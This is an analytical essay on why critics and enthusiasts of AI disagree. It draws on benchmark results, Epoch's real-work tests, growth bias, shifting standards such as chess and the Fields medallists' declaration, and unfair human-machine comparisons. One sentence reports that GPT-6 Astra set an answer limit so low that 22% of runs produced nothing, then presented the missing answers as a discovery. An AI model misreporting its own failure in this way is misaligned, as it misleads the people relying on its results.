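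The studies of overestimation provide only indirect evidence that people overrate AI or themselves to justify their effort or protect their self-image. In METR's survey, people who used AI more reported larger gains, perhaps to justify the time they had put into it. But people who benefit more from AI also have good reason to use it more, and practice may make them better at it. In the 2026 Aalto study, participants who reported planning and checking their work with AI more carefully also overestimated their scores slightly more. They may have been protecting an image of themselves as skilled users, or they may have rated themselves highly on everything.

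Participants in METR's survey said they would give up a median of 29% of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month. This suggests that they sincerely valued the tools, although the choice was hypothetical. It doesn't show whether they valued them because of real gains or because they had come to think of themselves as people who work with AI.

To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign some people to spend several hours learning an AI tool and others to spend the same time on something else. Both groups would then estimate the tool's accuracy from the same sample of its work and be paid for good estimates. If the people who had learned the tool overestimated its accuracy more than the others did, this would suggest that they were justifying the time they had spent, provided the training hadn't shown them only the tool's successes.

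## When critics and enthusiasts disagree without bias

Some people disagree about AI because they have used different models for different tasks, not because of pride or a wish to justify their effort. One person may have used last year's model on contracts while another used this month's on code, and both may be honestly reporting what they saw.

### Same name, different results

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and those within a group differ only in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers calculated how often a model is right on a single try, and how often it would make no mistakes if it answered all four questions in a group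 four times each.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries in a group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 85.7% | 49.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% |

Someone who says they have tried "GPT-6" could mean either of the first two models, and someone who says "Fable" could mean either of the others. Performance also depends on the reasoning setting, which many users never look at. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash completed 8.0% of the groups without a mistake when it did almost no reasoning before answering, and 44.7% on its high setting.

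The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. An enthusiast who says a top model is right 97 times in 100 is accurate, and so is a critic who says it fails at least once in about one group in seven. Which of these a person notices may depend on how much they use the model. If it fails 3% of the time at random, someone who asks one question has a 3% chance of seeing an absurd mistake, while someone who asks 50 has a 78% chance of seeing at least one.

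A model that failed 3% of the time at random would have got through only about 61% of the groups without a failure. The top models did much better, mainly because their mistakes were concentrated on certain questions, which they often got wrong on every try. But a model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail the others in its group. Two people can therefore ask almost the same question, get opposite results, and each get their own result again when they check.

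The researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had already failed, so a critic who quotes the 3% as AI's general failure rate on easy questions overstates the problem.

### Epoch AI's real-work test

Short questions with one right answer make up a small part of most jobs, so Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, tested models on its own work. In the first round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would use to judge an employee's work.

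A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. Again, none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of many benchmarks.

A critic can fairly point out that an employee who handed in any of this work would have had to redo it. In one pilot experiment from the first round, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented the missing answers as a discovery about the models it was testing. An enthusiast can reply that Fable 5.2 met about four-fifths of the requirements, and that two Claude models did as well as Epoch would expect of a contractor when analysing a data centre. Both can be right, because the same piece of work can be judged by what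 is expected of an employee or by what is expected of a contractor.

Neither side can conclude much more than this from the scores. Meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't mean AI can do 65% of the job, because the models may have met the easier ones, as Hong and colleagues warn. The failure on every task also depends on which tasks were included. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If researchers remove the tasks that AI can do, AI will keep failing the rest, however much of the organisation's work it takes over.

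### Checkable and open-ended work

People's work also affects which of a model's strengths they see. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics part of Epoch's index, but 164 on the software part, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A mathematician and a programmer who compared the two models carefully might well recommend different ones.

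*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) describes a wider split, a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Epoch's first round fits this pattern. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgement, and Fable 5.1 designed a cluttered graphic even though it had seen many examples of Epoch's style. People will therefore tend to see better work from AI if they use it to write code that tests can check than if they need it to decide what a chart should leave out.

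Kapoor and colleagues agree partly with both critics and enthusiasts. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend more on people and organisations than on those abilities. A person can therefore be enthusiastic about what AI can do but doubt that it will soon change an office.

AI doesn't always do well at tasks that are easy to check. Anyone can check how many mugs are steaming, yet 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* were errors of visual perception. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which contains visual puzzles such as counting tangled loops, the best model solved 9 out of 85 (10.6%), while three people averaged 96.1%. The split that Kapoor and colleagues describe is probably clearest for text and code.

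Some articles offer support to both critics and enthusiasts. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" done on a computer. He also says that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

### Old results

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings or animations, to the standard of a paid professional. At its release, the best system met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. That is about six times the original rate, but the model still failed roughly five projects out of six.

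On 8 November 2026, a reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' article gave 2.5% as the best result on the index. By then Anthropic had replaced Fable 5 with a newer version, so the figure was almost certainly out of date. The reader could have made this mistake without any bias, just by relying on an old article. The comment's main point, that AI does worse at paid work than on tests, would still hold with the correct figure.

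Old evidence misleads people more when they underestimate how fast AI has changed since. Suppose an AI system can handle tasks that take a person 5 minutes, and a year later it can handle 10-minute tasks. Someone who stops following AI after that year might assume that the length grows by another 5 minutes every year. If the length actually doubles every year, their error grows quickly.

| Years since the start | Steady gain of 5 minutes a year | Doubling every year |
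|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 3 | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 6 | 35 minutes | 320 minutes |

This is exponential growth bias, which Meikle and Bonner's experiments linked to people's low forecasts of AI's abilities. In one question, participants had to imagine that AI had become as intelligent as humans in 20 years' time and say how positive they felt about it. Their answers show how much they would welcome that future, which is different from how likely they think it is. Meikle illustrated motivated reasoning for the University of Kansas with the example of a man who has a 40% risk of cancer but puts it at 20% because he doesn't want cancer and has always been healthy. He added that such reasoning is most common when the facts are ambiguous.

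The experiments are therefore about forecasts rather than present ability. Someone who used a current model this morning can say how well it did without extrapolating, and the facts are less ambiguous than they are for 2046. Growth bias affects opinions of today's AI only when people rely on an old impression and guess how far AI has come since, as the person in the table did. It may explain some dismissive opinions among people who gave up on chatbots years ago, but it doesn't explain the opinions of a critic who uses the latest model every day nearly as well.

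Extrapolation can mislead enthusiasts too. Someone who has seen three doublings may expect ten more, but growth can slow. A critic whose evidence is old may still be right. The models that did badly on the visual puzzles in July now have successors, but only another test can show whether those successors do better.

### From chess to the Riemann hypothesis

People can also agree on what a machine has done and disagree about whether it matters. Enthusiasts often complain that critics redefine intelligence every time a machine meets the old standard. Pamela McCorduck made this complaint in her history of AI, *Machines Who Think* (1979), describing how each new success, such as playing good draughts, drew critics who said that it wasn't thinking. Santoro and Monin found that people value distinctively human traits more after reading about AI, which suggests that standards can shift in this way.

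In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and would do more than play chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a game in 1996 and a match in 1997. It searched about 200 million positions a second and could do nothing but play chess. Hofstadter told the *New York Times* in 1996 that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

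An enthusiast could call this moving the standard, because chess stopped counting as soon as a machine was good at it. But Hofstadter had predicted what playing chess would take, and Deep Blue proved him wrong. If people value a skill as a sign of some other quality, and a machine then turns out to have the skill without that quality, they have good reason to stop treating the skill as a sign of it.

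One test of whether a critic's standard has shifted is whether they stated it before the machine succeeded. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson passes, because in 1949 he said that no machine would equal the brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Someone who dismisses ChatGPT's poems on those grounds is applying a standard older than any program that could write a poem. Hofstadter fails the test, but for an acceptable reason. Failing therefore doesn't prove bad faith, but it is a reason to ask why the critic changed their mind.

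Passing also doesn't show that a criterion is useful. Alan Turing replied in 1950 that, by Jefferson's standard, nobody can be sure that anyone else thinks, because people can't feel each other's emotions.

Enthusiasts should have to pass the same test. Mollick settled on his definition of general intelligence in an article he wrote after using the model, and the definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and, as he says, most actual jobs. He still concluded that the model fell short of it, which makes it unlikely that he lowered the standard to get the answer he wanted, as a critic might suspect.

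### The Fields medallists' declaration

In September 2026 mathematicians faced the same charge. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, often called the Nobel Prize of mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept in the opening lines that AI can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics. But they write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the main goal of conceptual understanding, and that a flood of true-or-false answers could damage that goal. The dispute is therefore over what mathematicians should measure AI against, rather than whether AI is capable.

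The timing of the declaration looks bad for them, because it came a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, according to Howlett (2026) in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. Mathematicians have also long rewarded results. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), the researcher Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that departments count papers and journals compete for results. He finds it strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. In the other response, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose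 proof runs to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb.

The case that mathematicians held this purpose all along rests on older documents. Collas (2026) quotes the Fields medallist William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that what mathematicians produce is "human understanding". Thurston too had a computer in mind, the one Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used in 1976 to prove the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring regions must differ. The proof caused an argument, but Thurston thought that few people doubted the result. In his view, they wanted to understand why it was true, and they couldn't learn that from a machine's check of a huge number of cases.

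So the criterion passes the test by decades. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because mathematicians have written so much about their subject that one could find an early statement of almost any criterion. A fairer test is what each signatory said beforehand, and there is some evidence of this for Terence Tao. On 4 May 2026, about two weeks before AI's run of major results began, the Simons Foundation's *AI Will Be Top of Mind at ICM, Math's Biggest Conference* (2026) quoted him on the need to be aware of all the goals of mathematics, "not just the ones that can be efficiently resolved by computers". Tao had worked with AI for years and may have expected those results, but he had raised this concern before September.

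The stronger claim, that understanding is *the* primary goal and problem-solving only a means to it, is harder to defend. Gowers, a Fields medallist, agrees with much of the declaration but disagrees with this claim in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026). About 25 years ago, he argued in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* that some mathematicians seek understanding in order to solve problems, while others solve problems in order to understand. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and also didn't sign, is closer to the first group. He cares more about being first to solve a hard problem than about beauty, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). AI has met the standard that such mathematicians set themselves, and an enthusiast who says so is applying a standard that many mathematicians held.

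The declaration also contains an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The signatories say that a solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insights, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. If AI can produce solutions without such insights, a solved problem is no longer good evidence of progress in understanding, much as winning at chess stopped being good evidence of general intelligence. Whether AI's solutions lack insights depends on the proof, but at least some contain ideas that others can build on, since people soon found further uses for the method behind OpenAI's unit distance result.

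One can't infer these mathematicians' opinions from their interests. Gowers has had free access to OpenAI's models, which might incline him towards AI. But he also leads a group that studied how people find proofs so as to teach computers to do it, and language models have removed one of the main reasons for that work. The economist Tyler Cowen, who usually welcomes AI, admits in *The mathematicians rebel against AI* (Cowen, 2026) that his own status is at stake as AI learns economics. He still rejects the most cynical readings of the declaration and expects AI to benefit economics enormously.

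### The idealised human

Critics and enthusiasts may also think they are judging humans and AI by the same standard while applying it more strictly to one of them. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls one version of this "anthropofabulation". He coined the word in 2013 to describe how scientists studying animals sometimes compared a chimpanzee's actual behaviour with an exaggerated idea of human behaviour. His *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* makes the same objection to some criticism of AI. Critics say, for example, that an image-recognition system needs far more examples than a child does. Buckner replies that a child who plays with one toy sees it from many angles and distances, so counting it as a single example makes human learning look more efficient than it is.

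Results from *Humanity's First Exam* can be used to estimate how much an idealised human can distort a comparison. The models' headline score depends on getting 16 answers right in a row, which seems reasonable for questions that people find easy. But people who tried the original question in each group were right only 90.8% of the time. If their errors were random, a person would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time (0.908 to the power of 16), against an average of 86% for the top five models. The true human figure is probably higher, because people's errors cluster on certain questions, as the models' do, but nobody knows how much higher because each person answered a question only once.

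The choice of questions also favoured people. At first they got 80.3% of the answers right, and the figure rose to 90.8% after the researchers dropped questions that fewer than three out of four people answered correctly, along with others that were ambiguous or faulty. Some of that rise is luck. If everyone had an 80% chance on every question, keeping only those that at least three out of four people got right would still raise the score to 87.5%. The filter made sense because the researchers wanted questions that are easy for people, but a critic who uses this test to contrast unreliable machines with reliable humans is relying on an inflated human score.

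Faulty answer keys can have a similar effect. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard academic questions that AI companies often use to show progress. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of its physics questions and found that the official answers to 16 were wrong or physically impossible. A system that answered all 99 correctly would have scored about 84%, and a reader comparing that score with 100% would have concluded that the system still had considerable gaps in its knowledge of physics.

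### Tests that flatter the machine

The opposite mistake is to compare a machine with weaker people than the reader has in mind. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it said the model had scored in about the top 10% of candidates on a simulated American bar exam, which lawyers must pass to practise. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez found that this estimate seemed to rest on candidates who sat the exam in February, many of whom were retaking it after failing in July.

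| GPT-4 compared with | Candidates it beat overall | Candidates it beat on the essays |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's comparison group | About 90% | – |
| People taking the exam for the first time | About 62% | About 42% |
| People who passed | About 48% | About 15% |

Every row shows the same GPT-4 answers judged by a different standard. By Martínez's estimate, GPT-4 was about average among people who passed and well below average on the essays, the part most like a lawyer's work. A headline saying that AI beats 90% of would-be lawyers could therefore mislead readers into thinking that it would beat most lawyers. GPT-4 is long out of date, but readers can make the same mistake with any score given as a percentage of people beaten.

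Practice can also inflate an AI's test scores. Hong and colleagues note that developers sometimes train AI for a particular benchmark, as schools coach pupils for a university entrance test. A high score is then weaker evidence of ability at other tasks than the same score from a person who hadn't seen similar questions.

### Giving both sides the same test

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), by the psychologist Chaz Firestone, proposes making these comparisons fairer by putting machines under human limits, putting people under machine limits, or changing the task to suit both. Firestone had tested one such comparison with Zhenglong Zhou. Engineers had created meaningless patterns that image-recognition systems confidently labelled as everyday objects, and many people concluded that machines see nothing like we do. But the systems had to choose from a fixed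 list of labels, with no way to indicate that a pattern only looked a bit like a bagel, while people were free to say that it wasn't really anything. When Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess which label a machine had given, they usually guessed correctly. Part of the apparent difference between people and machines came from the different answers they were allowed to give.

In the test with nested sentences, Lampinen corrected the same kind of mismatch by adding worked examples to the models' prompts. Millière and Rathkopf use that case to illustrate bias against machines, but they don't conclude that every failure can be excused this way. They recommend combining behavioural tests with studies of a model's internal workings, and revising the tests as researchers learn which abilities the model's method involves.

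*CogGym* (2026), a large collection of published psychology experiments adapted for AI models, raises the concern that a poor match between models' and people's answers may come from how researchers standardised the material. Researchers can check this by giving the adapted version to new human participants. If the new participants also answer differently from the original ones, the adaptation is at least partly to blame.

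Holding AI to a higher standard than people can be fair. Different people tend to make different mistakes, so a second opinion often catches them, but millions of people may get the same wrong answer from the same model. Switching to another model may not help either. In one group of spatial questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, although they rarely failed the other three. A hospital might reasonably accept a 3% error rate from each of its doctors but refuse it from a program that all of them consult. If the hospital's managers state this standard and their reason for it before they see the program's results, an enthusiast can dispute the reason instead of accusing them of bias.
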